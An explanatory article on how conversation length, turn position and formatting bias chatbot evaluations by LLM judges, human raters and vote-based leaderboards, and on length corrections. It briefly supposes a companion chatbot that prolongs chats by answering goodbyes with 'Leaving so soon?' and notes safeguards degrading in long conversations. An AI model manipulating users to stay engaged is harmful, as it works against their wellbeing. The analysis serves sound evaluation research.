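Some evaluators tell the judge to ignore length. In *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews*, De Baer and colleagues used GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B both to generate interviews and to judge them. They generated four interviews from each of 100 summarized job histories, varying the model and whether it received one prompt for the whole interview or separate prompts for the interviewer and the candidate. The judges compared two interviews at a time and chose the one that seemed less likely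 to be AI-generated. Their instructions included the sentence "Do not consider conversation length as a factor".

The researchers checked whether length still predicted the results and found a slight penalty for longer interviews and a larger advantage for longer utterances. They conclude that the instruction effectively counters a preference for longer text, although utterance length may still matter. But they don't report a test without the instruction, so the judges might have shown the same small effect anyway.

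The method of generation may also explain both effects. With GPT-4o as the judge, the method with separate prompts won 71% of its comparisons, and the single-prompt method won 2%. Interview length differed between methods, and the regression apparently used length as its only predictor. If interviews from the better method also had longer utterances, the regression would have found a preference for long utterances even if the judges had ignored length. Comparing long and short interviews generated by the same method would remove this problem.

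A small effect of total length can hide two large ones. The total length of a dialogue is the number of messages multiplied by their average length, so doubling either one doubles the total. Let *a* be the change in score when the number of messages doubles and *b* the change when their average length doubles. If the two quantities vary independently, a regression on total length estimates a weighted average:

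(*a* × *V*<sub>number</sub> + *b* × *V*<sub>length</sub>) / (*V*<sub>number</sub> + *V*<sub>length</sub>),

where each *V* is the variance of that quantity, measured in doublings. If *a* is −1.2, *b* is +1.0 and the variances are equal, the estimate is −0.1. An evaluator would conclude that length hardly matters, even though a chatbot could gain a full point by doubling the length of its messages. In another test set, where messages vary more in length than in number, the same judge would appear to like long dialogues.

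The consultations fit this explanation, because all candidates had the same number of turns and longer text ranked much higher. An evaluator should include both the number of turns and the average message length in the same regression. De Baer and colleagues tested total length and utterance length in separate regressions, so their results can't show whether judges dislike extra messages as such, or whether longer utterances help when the number of messages stays the same.

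### The position of a problem in the dialogue

A longer dialogue has more places where something can go wrong, and the place can affect the score. Ivry and Watanabe (2026), in *LALM-as-a-Judge*, tested this with 100 safe, artificial spoken dialogues of 3 to 10 turns. They made 24,000 unsafe versions, each by replacing a single turn with a message from one of eight categories, such as threats or harassment, at one of five levels of severity. The judges gave every dialogue a safety score from 0 to 1.

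The researchers measured a judge's sensitivity by its average drop in score at whichever severity level produced the smallest drop. For dialogues with *ℓ* turns, the position bias for the last turn is

PB<sub>*ℓ*</sub> = sensitivity(turn *ℓ* unsafe) − sensitivity(turn 1 unsafe).

A value of zero means that an unsafe message costs the same at the start and at the end. The table gives the average size of this bias over all dialogue lengths, ignoring its sign, when the judges had accurate transcripts:

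| Judge and input | Sensitivity | Average position bias |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, transcript | 0.457 | 0.310 |
| Qwen2-Audio, transcript | 0.229 | 0.029 |
| Qwen2-Audio, transcript and audio | 0.231 | 0.294 |

Llama was the most sensitive judge, but its reaction depended heavily on where in the dialogue the unsafe message appeared. Adding audio to the transcript left Qwen2-Audio's sensitivity almost unchanged but made its position bias about ten times as large. Some judges were equally stable at all dialogue lengths, while others became more biased as dialogues got longer, and for these judges the effect of position depended on length.

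This can distort a comparison within a length band. If two chatbots each send one unsafe message in a ten-turn dialogue, one usually early and the other usually late, a judge like Llama may score them very differently. The average ignores the sign, so it doesn't show which chatbot would benefit. An evaluator can find out by inserting the same error at the beginning, middle and end of a few test dialogues.

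The evidence is stronger for position than for length because each dialogue is tested with the unsafe message in each position in turn, while the different lengths come from different dialogues, about a dozen for each length. The test also covers only a single unsafe message per dialogue, in artificial speech. A problem that builds up over several turns may affect judges differently.

### Social bias across turns

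Position also matters in tests of social bias, here because the questions change from turn to turn. *FairMT-Bench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave models five scripted prompts in a row and checked their replies for stereotypes and toxic statements, counting a prompt and its reply as one turn. The share of biased replies rose over the dialogue and in most tasks jumped at the last turn. Fan and colleagues conclude that bias accumulates.

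However, the scripts also become more provocative as they go on. In one task, the first turns ask neutral questions in a fixed format, and only the last asks a biased one. A jump in bias at the fifth turn therefore reflects the fifth question as much as the length of the dialogue. To separate the two, Fan and colleagues also gave the models the last prompt on its own. Most models were more biased with the earlier conversation than without it, but Gemma was less biased. This comparison is imperfect because some last prompts refer to a social group only as "they", and the earlier turns are needed to identify the group.

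Hida, Kaneko and colleagues (2026), in *DyMT-ESB*, replaced the script with a simulated user. GPT-4o mini started from a stereotype and wrote each new question in response to the tested model's last reply, following the same instructions at every turn. The researchers ran 240 stereotypes through six models for up to ten turns, again counting a question and its reply as one turn. They report two measures:

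- The per-turn ratio is the share of replies at a given turn that are biased.
- The cumulative ratio is the share of dialogues with at least one biased reply up to that turn.

The per-turn ratio fluctuated without rising steadily. The cumulative ratio, which can never fall, grew by 7.92 to 11.25 percentage points between turns 5 and 10, depending on the model. This growth means that a five-turn test misses some biased dialogues, but it isn't evidence that models become more biased as dialogues get longer.

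The cumulative ratio sometimes grew more slowly than a constant risk per turn would produce. By turn 5, 16% to 24% of Gemma3-12B's dialogues contained a biased reply, depending on the instructions to the simulated user. If the remaining dialogues had faced the same risk over the next five turns, the ratio would have risen by another 14 to 18 percentage points, but it rose by 9.6. Some stereotypes probably elicit biased replies early, so the remaining dialogues are mostly on topics that the model handles well.

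When chatbots' dialogues differ in length, the choice between these measures can determine which chatbot looks more biased. If two chatbots each have a 4% risk of a biased reply at every turn, 18% of five-turn dialogues and 34% of ten-turn dialogues will contain at least one. On the cumulative measure, the chatbot with longer dialogues looks almost twice as biased. Comparing both at the same turn or using the per-turn ratio avoids this if the users' questions are similar.

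### Human raters and the format of the rating

People can also react to length, and how much they do depends on how the evaluator asks for their ratings. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) compared the standard version of the chatbot BlenderBot, which had to write at least 20 tokens per reply, with a copy that had no minimum. They also compared the standard version with a much smaller one and with one that had no special training on dialogue. Conversations had six messages from each speaker.

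Raters either saw two chatbots side by side or rated one at a time, and they judged either each reply or the whole conversation. When the question was which chatbot they would prefer to talk to, the standard version's win rates were:

| Rating format | Against no minimum length | Against the smaller model | Against no dialogue training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, each reply | 74% | 49% | 93% |
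| Side by side, whole conversation | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| One at a time, each reply | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| One at a time, whole conversation | 58% | 60% | 71% |

For whole conversations, showing the chatbots side by side raised the win rate of the version with longer replies by 19 points. It made almost no difference in the other two comparisons, so side-by-side rating does not make raters more sensitive to every difference. Smith and colleagues suggest that raters notice a difference in length more easily when they can see both texts at once. The evidence for this interaction between length and rating format comes from a single pair of chatbots.

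The raters may have had good reason to prefer the longer replies. They often gave reasons such as "information" and "detailed", and a five-word reply can be dull. But a chatbot that gains 19 points only when raters see its competitor may gain less with ordinary users, who usually talk to one chatbot at a time. Rating chatbots separately is closer to that situation, but the scores varied so much from day to day that Smith and colleagues had to collect them for all the models at the same time.

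A reply's position in the conversation also mattered. When raters scored every reply and then the whole conversation, their scores for later replies predicted the overall rating more strongly, which suggests that they remembered recent messages best. An early mistake in a long conversation may therefore have little effect on the overall rating. Very short conversations may give raters little to judge. BlenderBot's win rates in the side-by-side format were closest to 50% in the first reply or two, probably because most conversations began with greetings.

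## Votes and conversation length on deployed systems

The raters in Smith and colleagues' experiments followed a fixed format, but on a public comparison site anyone can judge chatbots on any question, after as many turns as they like. The best-known site, Arena, opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. As on Compar:IA, visitors compare two anonymous chatbots and can ask follow-up questions before they vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the chatbots' names only after the vote and doesn't count votes cast after the names are revealed.

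Both chatbots answer the same user messages, so they always have the same number of turns when the user votes. Within one comparison, the two conversations can differ in length only because one chatbot writes more than the other. The number of turns varies between comparisons.

### The Bradley–Terry model

A plain win rate is unfair to a chatbot that happens to meet strong opponents. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, avoids this by giving each chatbot *a* a single strength, *β*<sub>*a*</sub>, and predicting that

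P(A beats B) = *σ*(*β*<sub>A</sub> − *β*<sub>B</sub>), where *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>).

The difference in strength is the natural logarithm of A's odds of winning. If A beats C 75% of the time and C beats B 60% of the time, A's odds against B are 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, which is a win rate of 82%, even if no one has compared A and B directly. With many chatbots, a logistic regression finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. Sites usually multiply the strengths by 400 / ln 10 and add a constant such as 1,000. A chatbot rated 100 points higher than another should then win 64% of their comparisons, and a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

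Chatbot Arena adopted this model in December 2023. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) found it accurate only when every chatbot has a similar number of comparisons. Otherwise, a new chatbot can look stronger than it is. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* requires at least 1,000 votes before a chatbot appears in the ranking. The site also gives less weight to votes on pairings that occur often, which widens the confidence intervals.

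### Adding style to the model

Style control adds differences in length and formatting to the same regression:

P(A beats B) = *σ*(*β*<sub>A</sub> − *β*<sub>B</sub> + Σ<sub>*f*</sub> *γ*<sub>*f*</sub>*z*<sub>*f*</sub>).

Each *z*<sub>*f*</sub> measures how much the two answers differ in one feature, such as length, and *γ*<sub>*f*</sub> is the effect of that difference on the vote. LMSYS, the research group that founded Chatbot Arena, used four features in *Does style matter?* (2024): the number of tokens, headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature, it divided the difference between the two answers' counts by the sum of the counts and standardized the result. A gap of 20 tokens is therefore treated as much larger between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

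Suppose that A has an adjusted rating of 1,040 and B one of 1,000, which is a difference in strength of 0.230. A writes 400 tokens and B writes 800, with the same formatting. The relative difference in length is (400 − 800) / 1,200 = −0.33. If the standard deviation of this measure is also 0.33 (an invented figure) and its mean is zero, *z* is −1. LMSYS estimated a length coefficient of 0.249, so

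P(A beats B) = *σ*(0.230 − 0.249) = 49.5%.

If A and B wrote answers of equal length, A would win 55.7% of the time. If A always wrote half as much as B, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model would rate the two almost equal, whereas style control would put A 40 points ahead. At this coefficient, one standard deviation of length corresponds to 43 rating points.

The regression can separate length from strength only because the ratio of two chatbots' answer lengths varies between comparisons. If B always wrote exactly twice as much as A, votes between them couldn't show whether B was winning because of length or something else. Style control estimates the effect of length mostly from this variation, then uses the estimate to correct for consistent differences in length between chatbots. This correction works only if a chatbot that is always wordy gains as much from its extra words as one that is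 occasionally wordy.

The adjustment also controls for features of the chatbot's own answers, so it can remove the effect of quality along with that of wordiness. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation may make the answer both longer and better. The group therefore described its results as observational and planned to run randomized trials of length and formatting.

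### Style control since 2024

LMSYS introduced style control in August 2024, citing length-controlled AlpacaEval as a recent use of the technique. It published the ranks with and without each part of the adjustment, including these:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
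| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249 compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. But controlling for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus up eight places, while controlling for length alone moved it up two. A coefficient describes the effect of a typical difference between answers, but a model's rank also depends on how unusual its style is. The formatting coefficients are also larger when length is left out (e.g. 0.111 for lists), because they then include part of the effect of length.

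In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji and to how positive or negative an answer sounds. Style control has been the default in the site's ranking since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena*, and LMArena has published the code in *Arena-Rank*. But Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the site went back to ranking chatbots that search the web without style control by default, because style affected votes on search answers differently.

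In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary chats, in which a user talks to one chosen chatbot, into comparisons between two randomly chosen ones. In May, it began counting votes on these comparisons in its rankings. This change matters more for long conversations because the comparisons start with an existing conversation. They also contain longer questions, harder tasks and more coding than Arena's other comparisons.

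Arena found two new biases in these votes. Users favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns. The regression now has a term for each. Without the second term, a company whose chatbots people often choose for ordinary chats could gain an advantage in the ranking, because its models would have written the earlier turns in more of the conversations. Controlling for the length of the new answers wouldn't remove that advantage.

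### Counting style over every turn

*RSI Arena* shows how much style coefficients can vary between two sets of votes. In this experiment, ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model. In October 2026, visitors to a comparison site judged these chatbots against each other and against NVIDIA Instruct, the chatbot that NVIDIA itself had built from that model. Each agent then received the votes on its own chatbot and had three days to improve it before a new round of voting. The table compares the style coefficients from the two rounds with the earlier ones from LMSYS:

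| Feature | LMSYS, 2024 | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold passages | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

The length coefficient more than doubled between the rounds, but the difference is only about 1.7 standard errors and may be chance. The ratings are based on 795 votes in the first round and 1,096 in the second, far too few to separate the effects of features that usually occur together. In the first round, the length coefficient was not clearly distinguishable from zero (95% interval −0.036 to 0.370), although the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. That share rose from 57% when the answers were nearly equal in length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long. The regression attributed part of this advantage to lists and bold text, and part to the strength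 of the chatbots that wrote long answers.

The researchers added up the tokens, headers, lists and bold passages over all the turns of a comparison. The total can hide differences that a user notices. Suppose one chatbot writes 200 tokens and then 800, and the other writes 600 and then 400. The total length difference is zero, but a user who votes mainly on the latest answer has seen one twice as long as the other. Adding up the turns probably made little difference here, because only 86 of the 1,291 accepted comparisons in the first round had a follow-up question. On a site with longer conversations, an evaluator could enter the lengths of the last reply and the earlier ones as separate variables.

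In the first round, style control narrowed the gap between the best and worst of the ten trained chatbots from 365 points to 208. The best of the ten, trained by an agent running on GPT-6 Astra, trailed NVIDIA Instruct by 1,161 to 1,182 before the adjustment and drew level at 1,095 to 1,094 after it. The two were also level in the second round's adjusted ratings. In an extra set of 65 direct comparisons, however, users chose NVIDIA Instruct 39 times and the Astra-trained chatbot 18 times. Adjusted ratings estimate what users would choose if the answers had the same length and formatting, so they are a poor guide to what users will choose when length and formatting differ.

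Between the rounds, the median answer from the chatbot trained by an agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grew from 61 tokens to 508, and the chatbot's adjusted rating rose from 207 points below NVIDIA Instruct to 35 below. If the adjustment removed every effect of length, the extra tokens alone could not have caused this rise. Some of the gain may be real, since a 61-token answer often leaves out something useful. But the adjustment may also be too weak for extremely short answers, because it assumes that every step in relative length has the same effect.

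### Votes on Compar:IA

*What Wins a Vote?* applies style control to a much larger set of votes, 137,293 in French from the July 2026 data release of the French government's site Compar:IA. The rankings cover the 116 models with at least 100 comparisons. The researchers left out ties and kept only one vote per conversation. The site had paired the models at random in 72% of the comparisons, and the user had picked them in another 19%.

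For 11.2% of the votes, the conversation continued afterwards, so the researchers rebuilt each conversation as it stood when the user voted and ignored everything later. Suppose A writes 300 tokens and B writes 500, and the user votes for B. The user then asks two more questions, and by the end A has written 2,000 tokens and B 1,500. An analysis of the finished conversation would record a win for the model that wrote less, although the user chose the longer answer. The later text may also be a result of the vote, because the site then reveals the models' names, which may prompt the user to continue.

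Counting turns in the finished conversations would also have given the wrong numbers. At the time of the vote, 15,552 conversations had more than one user message. Users cast 15,357 votes before the end of their conversation, some of them in those same 15,552 conversations. If nearly all of the 15,357 votes came after the first answer, using finished conversations would have almost doubled the number of multi-turn votes.

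The full regression includes length, formatting, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure. An answer one standard deviation longer had 8.3% higher odds of winning (95% interval: 5.7% to 10.6%). Between two otherwise equal answers, this raises the longer one's chance of winning from 50% to 52%. The odds were also 11.0% higher per standard deviation of bold text and 16.8% higher per standard deviation of vocabulary variety, measured within stretches of 50 words.

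The 8.3% can't be compared directly with LMSYS's coefficient (28% higher odds), because the French study standardizes the plain difference in tokens and LMSYS standardizes the relative difference. The 8.3% also probably understates the advantage of longer answers. The French regression includes another measure of vocabulary, the share of different words in the whole answer, which falls automatically as an answer gets longer. Lower values of this measure went with more wins, so some of the advantage of longer answers shows up in the vocabulary coefficient instead of the length coefficient.

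Length also had a larger effect among shorter answers. When the researchers split the data at the median, greater length was associated with 44.6% higher odds among shorter answers and 6.3% higher odds among longer ones. A single coefficient for all answers is therefore too small for short ones and too large for long ones, at least when length is measured as the difference in tokens. Evaluators who use style control could check for this by estimating the coefficient separately in several length bands.

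### One turn and several turns

The researchers also compared votes after one user message with votes after two or more. These are the odds increases per standard deviation in the full regression:

| Feature | One user message | Two or more |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 10.9% | 7.7% |
| Bold text | 15.8% | 3.1% |
| Headers | 8.6% | 3.5% |
| Varied vocabulary | 16.2% | 13.7% |

The drops for bold text and headers are statistically significant, but those for length and vocabulary are not. In a separate regression with formatting alone, the figure for bold text fell from 30.1% to 7.4%, and the drop was the same after controlling for the topic of the conversation. One explanation is that users rely on bold text and headers when they have little else to judge by. By the third answer, they have also seen how each chatbot follows instructions and responds to corrections.

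However, the researchers call the difference descriptive, because users choose whether to continue. If half of all users liked bold text and voted for it immediately, while the other half didn't care about it and asked another question first, bold text would predict votes after one turn but not later, even though nobody had changed their mind. Users can also vote at once when one of the first answers is good and the other is bad, so the longer conversations may contain more pairs that are hard to tell apart.

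The way the study counts formatting could also weaken the link between bold text and votes in longer conversations. The study adds up the bold passages in all the answers so far and uses the plain difference between the totals. Ten extra bold passages are conspicuous in a single answer but less so when they are spread over four. The vocabulary measure would be unaffected because it is an average. But the figure for lists hardly changed in the formatting regression, and the figure for emoji rose from 2.4% to 6.0%, so the counting method can't be the whole explanation.

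Researchers could settle whether long conversations make users less sensitive to presentation by running an experiment that shows users the same answers with and without bold text, after either one turn or several turns fixed in advance. Without such an experiment, evaluators shouldn't conclude that long conversations have this effect.

### Does the adjusted ranking measure ability better?

The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. Adjusting for length and formatting, which the public Compar:IA ranking does by default, changed that ranking just as much. On July 27, 2026, GPT-5.3 was 47th without the adjustment and first with it, while Mistral Medium went from second to 28th.

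These changes may look like improvements to anyone who already thinks GPT-5.3 is the better model. To test whether they are improvements without relying on that expectation, the researchers compared the rankings with benchmarks that don't use votes. If length and formatting only add error to the votes, removing their effects should bring the ranking closer to the benchmarks. The table gives some of the rank correlations, where 1 means an identical order. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, LiveBench covers a range of tasks, and Aider Polyglot tests coding.

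| Benchmark | Models compared | No adjustment | Formatting only | Full adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks in the study, and the full adjustment lowered it with six. None of the changes is statistically clear. For the Epoch index, the interval for the full adjustment runs from a fall of 0.199 to a rise of 0.005. The results are therefore weak evidence that the adjustment removes some real quality, and they do not support the idea that the adjusted ranking measures ability better. They also do not cover the most striking changes to individual models, because neither GPT-5.3 nor Mistral Medium is among the 38 models matched with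 the Epoch index.

A comparison with LMArena gave different results. Adjusting for formatting slightly raised the correlation with all four LMArena rankings the researchers tried, and the full adjustment lowered it. Again, most of the changes could be due to chance. LMArena also ranks chatbots by votes, so agreement with it shows only that users of the two sites have similar preferences.

The researchers recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. The raw ranking reflects what users chose, and the gap between the two shows how much a model's position depends on its presentation. The data don't identify users, so one person may have cast many of the votes, and the true uncertainty in both rankings could be larger than the published intervals.

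### Conversation length as a measure of success

Some evaluators don't correct for conversation length at all but use it as the score. Whether a long conversation then counts as good or bad depends on the product. In *PARADISE* (1997), an early framework for spoken dialogue systems such as telephone timetable services, Walker, Litman and colleagues treated length as a cost. They defined performance as

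*α* N(*κ*) − Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w*<sub>*i*</sub> N(*c*<sub>*i*</sub>),

where *κ* measures how well the system completed the task, each *c*<sub>*i*</sub> is a cost, such as the number of utterances or the time taken, and N puts the measures on a common scale. They found the weights by regressing users' satisfaction ratings on task success and the costs. A caller who wants a train time gains nothing from four extra questions.

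In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) counted longer conversations as a success on Chai, an app for chatting with invented characters. They used mean conversation length to measure how engaging a chatbot was, and trained a second model on signals from users' behavior to reject unpromising replies before users saw them. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised the share of users who came back by more than 30%. Because the tests compared separate groups of users, they are better evidence than ordinary logs that the chatbot caused the longer conversations, but they don't show that users were better off.

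Conversations can be equally long for very different reasons. *AI陪伴，聊天时间越长就越好吗？* (倔牛聊陪伴AI, 2026), a Chinese review of research on AI companions, describes four possible reasons for a three-hour chat. The user may be writing a story with a character, talking through a painful event, explaining the same thing again to a chatbot that doesn't understand, or trying to leave while the chatbot keeps asking questions. A developer could lengthen conversations by having the chatbot answer every goodbye with "Leaving so soon?"

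Findings on wellbeing are also mixed. In experiments published in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in 2025, talking to an AI companion reduced people's loneliness for the moment, in one case about as much as talking to a person. But in a four-week study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI that year, people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less socially active.

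In the MIT and OpenAI study, 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned whether people used text or voice and what kinds of topics they discussed, and found no clear overall difference between these groups. They did not assign how long people chatted, so lonely people may have chosen to chat more, just as users of Compar:IA choose whether to ask another question.

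A 2026 survey of 1,131 American users of Character.AI, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, found lower wellbeing among people who used the chatbot mainly for companionship, especially those who were most involved with it and confided in it most. Another 2026 survey, of 612 Chinese users in *Frontiers in Psychology*, found that people who chatted more often were more attached to the chatbot, and that more attached users tended to be less lonely and more satisfied with their lives. As 倔牛聊陪伴AI points out, neither survey can show what caused what. But they are enough to rule out using conversation length as a stand-in for wellbeing, since longer conversations can accompany higher wellbeing in one group of users and lower wellbeing in another.

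To find out whether longer use helps or harms people, developers of a companion app would have to vary how long people use it, for instance by randomly giving some users a chatbot that ends conversations sooner. They would then have to ask all the users in the experiment about their wellbeing weeks later, including those who had stopped using the app.

### Safeguards in long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that its safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations than in short ones, because parts of a model's safety training may degrade as the conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide but many messages later give an answer that violates the safeguards. This is a strong reason to include long conversations in evaluations, even though they are rare in most chat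 logs and take a lot of work to judge.

The company did not publish failure rates by length with this statement, so we can't tell how large the problem is or at what length it begins. But the company has access to its users' conversations and was describing a weakness in its own product. Very long conversations are normal in some products. In the Character.AI study, 237 users also shared their chats, which averaged about 100 messages per session.

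Long conversations can contain a large share of the failures even if they are rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 conversations are long, and the safeguards fail in 5% of them and in 0.1% of the rest. Each group contains about ten failures. An evaluator who drops the long conversations loses 2% of the data but about half of the failures, and the measured failure rate falls from about 0.2% to 0.1% even though the chatbot has not changed.

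## Correcting scores for length

Style control adjusts votes for length after users have cast them. Evaluators can do the same with LLM judges' verdicts and checklist scores, by fitting a regression or deducting points for extra text. Both methods require an estimate of how much a score rises with length when quality stays the same.

### The regression behind length-controlled AlpacaEval

In the original AlpacaEval, a model could raise its win rate against the baseline simply by writing more. Dubois and colleagues therefore estimated what the win rate would be if the model's replies were as long as the baseline's. Their regression predicts the probability that the judge prefers model *m* to baseline *b* on instruction *x*:

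P(*m* wins on *x*) = *σ*(*θ*<sub>*m*</sub> − *θ*<sub>*b*</sub> + *φ*<sub>*m*</sub> tanh(*d*<sub>*x*</sub> / *s*) + (*ψ*<sub>*m*</sub> − *ψ*<sub>*b*</sub>)*γ*<sub>*x*</sub>).

The first two symbols are the general strengths of the model and the baseline. In the length term, *d*<sub>*x*</sub> is the length of the model's reply minus the length of the baseline's, *s* is the standard deviation of these differences, and *φ*<sub>*m*</sub> is the effect of length for this model. The tanh function levels off, so a difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76, two as 0.96 and three as almost 1. In the instruction term, *γ*<sub>*x*</sub> is the difficulty of the instruction, and the *ψ* values let difficulty affect the two models differently.

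Suppose the model term is −0.4, *φ*<sub>*m*</sub> is 0.8, the instruction term is 0.1, and the model's reply is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The predicted chance of winning is *σ*(−0.4 + 0.8 × 0.76 + 0.1) = *σ*(0.31), or 58%. Setting the length term to zero gives *σ*(−0.4 + 0.1) = *σ*(−0.3), or 43%. The length-controlled win rate is the average of this adjusted probability over all 805 instructions. A model compared with itself still scores 50%, which would not be true under most other corrections, such as dividing the win rate by length.

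The correction made the benchmark much harder to manipulate. When one GPT-4 model was told to be concise or detailed, its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The concise version still scored 8 points lower than the model's ordinary replies. Either the correction is too weak for very short replies, or those replies left out something useful.

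Correcting for length also changed the ranking. An older GPT-4 model that wrote 44% less than the baseline moved up 20 places, as its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. The win rate of Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM, an open model that wrote 23% more than the baseline, fell from 33.2% to 29.7%. Dubois and colleagues suspect that some open models had exploited the judge's preference for length.

Dubois and colleagues fitted *φ*<sub>*m*</sub> separately for each model, using how its results varied with the length of its replies. This is only valid if, after accounting for difficulty, the model doesn't give better answers on the instructions where it writes more. A developer could violate this assumption by cutting only the weak answers to a few characters. The regression would then attribute the losses to length, and setting the length term to zero would remove them. With GPT-4 answers cut in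 this way, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. They reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2% by penalizing large values of *φ*<sub>*m*</sub> in the fitting, which hardly affected ordinary models.

They also tried two simpler corrections. One divides the win rate by a function of the average difference in length. The other averages a model's win rate on replies longer than the baseline's with its win rate on shorter ones, which is direct standardization with two length bands.

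| Method | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation between concise, ordinary and detailed replies | Points gained by cutting weak answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Regression | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Division by a function of length | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Two bands | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

A developer can easily exploit the two-band method by cutting the weak answers. The longer band then contains only good answers but still makes up half the score.

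### Agreement with an unadjusted ranking

The main evidence that the regression improved AlpacaEval is that its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, which means the typical disagreement between the two rankings fell from about 3.8 places to 2.2. The rise in correlation is not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.07).

A bigger problem is that the Arena ranking of early 2024 was itself not adjusted for length. LMSYS introduced style control only that August, and found that voters also favored longer answers. Dubois and colleagues call the Arena a "silver standard" and acknowledge that its users may pay attention to surface features. A metric that agrees more closely with the Arena therefore does not necessarily measure quality better.

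An invented example shows how both biases could produce this result. Suppose quality and length vary independently between models and have the same spread, an Arena rating is quality plus 0.2 times length, and the LLM judge's score is quality plus 0.6 times length. The rating and the score then correlate at 0.94. Removing the whole length effect from the judge's score raises the correlation to 0.98, even though the Arena ratings still contain a length effect. Removing only two-thirds of it would raise the correlation to 1, because the judge's score would then have the same length bias as the Arena ratings.

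The rise therefore suggests that the GPT-4 judge rewarded length much more than Arena voters did. It can't show whether the regression removed the right amount of the length effect. To test that, Dubois and colleagues would have needed a ranking by people whose preferences did not depend on length, or at least one that had been corrected for length.

### Fixed deductions on HealthBench

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of conversations about health, scores replies against checklists. As on DistressBench, a longer reply has more chances to satisfy an item. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) introduces this correction, on a scale of 0 to 100:

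adjusted score = raw score − *r* × (*L* − 2,000) / 500,

where *L* is the length of the final reply in characters. For HealthBench Professional, which covers requests from clinicians, *r* is 1.47. A reply of 3,500 characters loses 4.41 points, and one of 1,000 characters gains 2.94. Unlike a penalty written into the judge's instructions, this deduction doesn't affect how the judge applies the checklist.

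To choose the rates, OpenAI ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and measured how the score changed with length. The rate is 2.99 for the main HealthBench, 3.92 for its hard subset and 0.20 for its consensus subset, where most models already score around 95 and have little room to improve. Changing the reference length of 2,000 characters would move all scores by the same amount and leave the gaps between models unchanged, but changing the value of *r* can alter the models' ranking.

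The table combines the main HealthBench results from that card with those from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026):

| Model | Mean length in characters | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
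| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2,285 | 58.7 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,930 | 55.4 | 55.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

GPT-5.1 has the best raw score and the worst adjusted one, while GPT-6 Astra rises from sixth place to first. Astra's adjusted lead over GPT-5 depends on the exact rate. GPT-5 scored 6.2 points more with 1,144 more characters, so the two would tie at a rate of 6.2 / (1,144 / 500) = 2.71 points per 500 characters. The actual rate is only about a tenth higher. On HealthBench Professional, by contrast, Astra has the highest raw score of the nine models (68.2) and wrote the shortest replies, so no deduction for length could move it out of first place.

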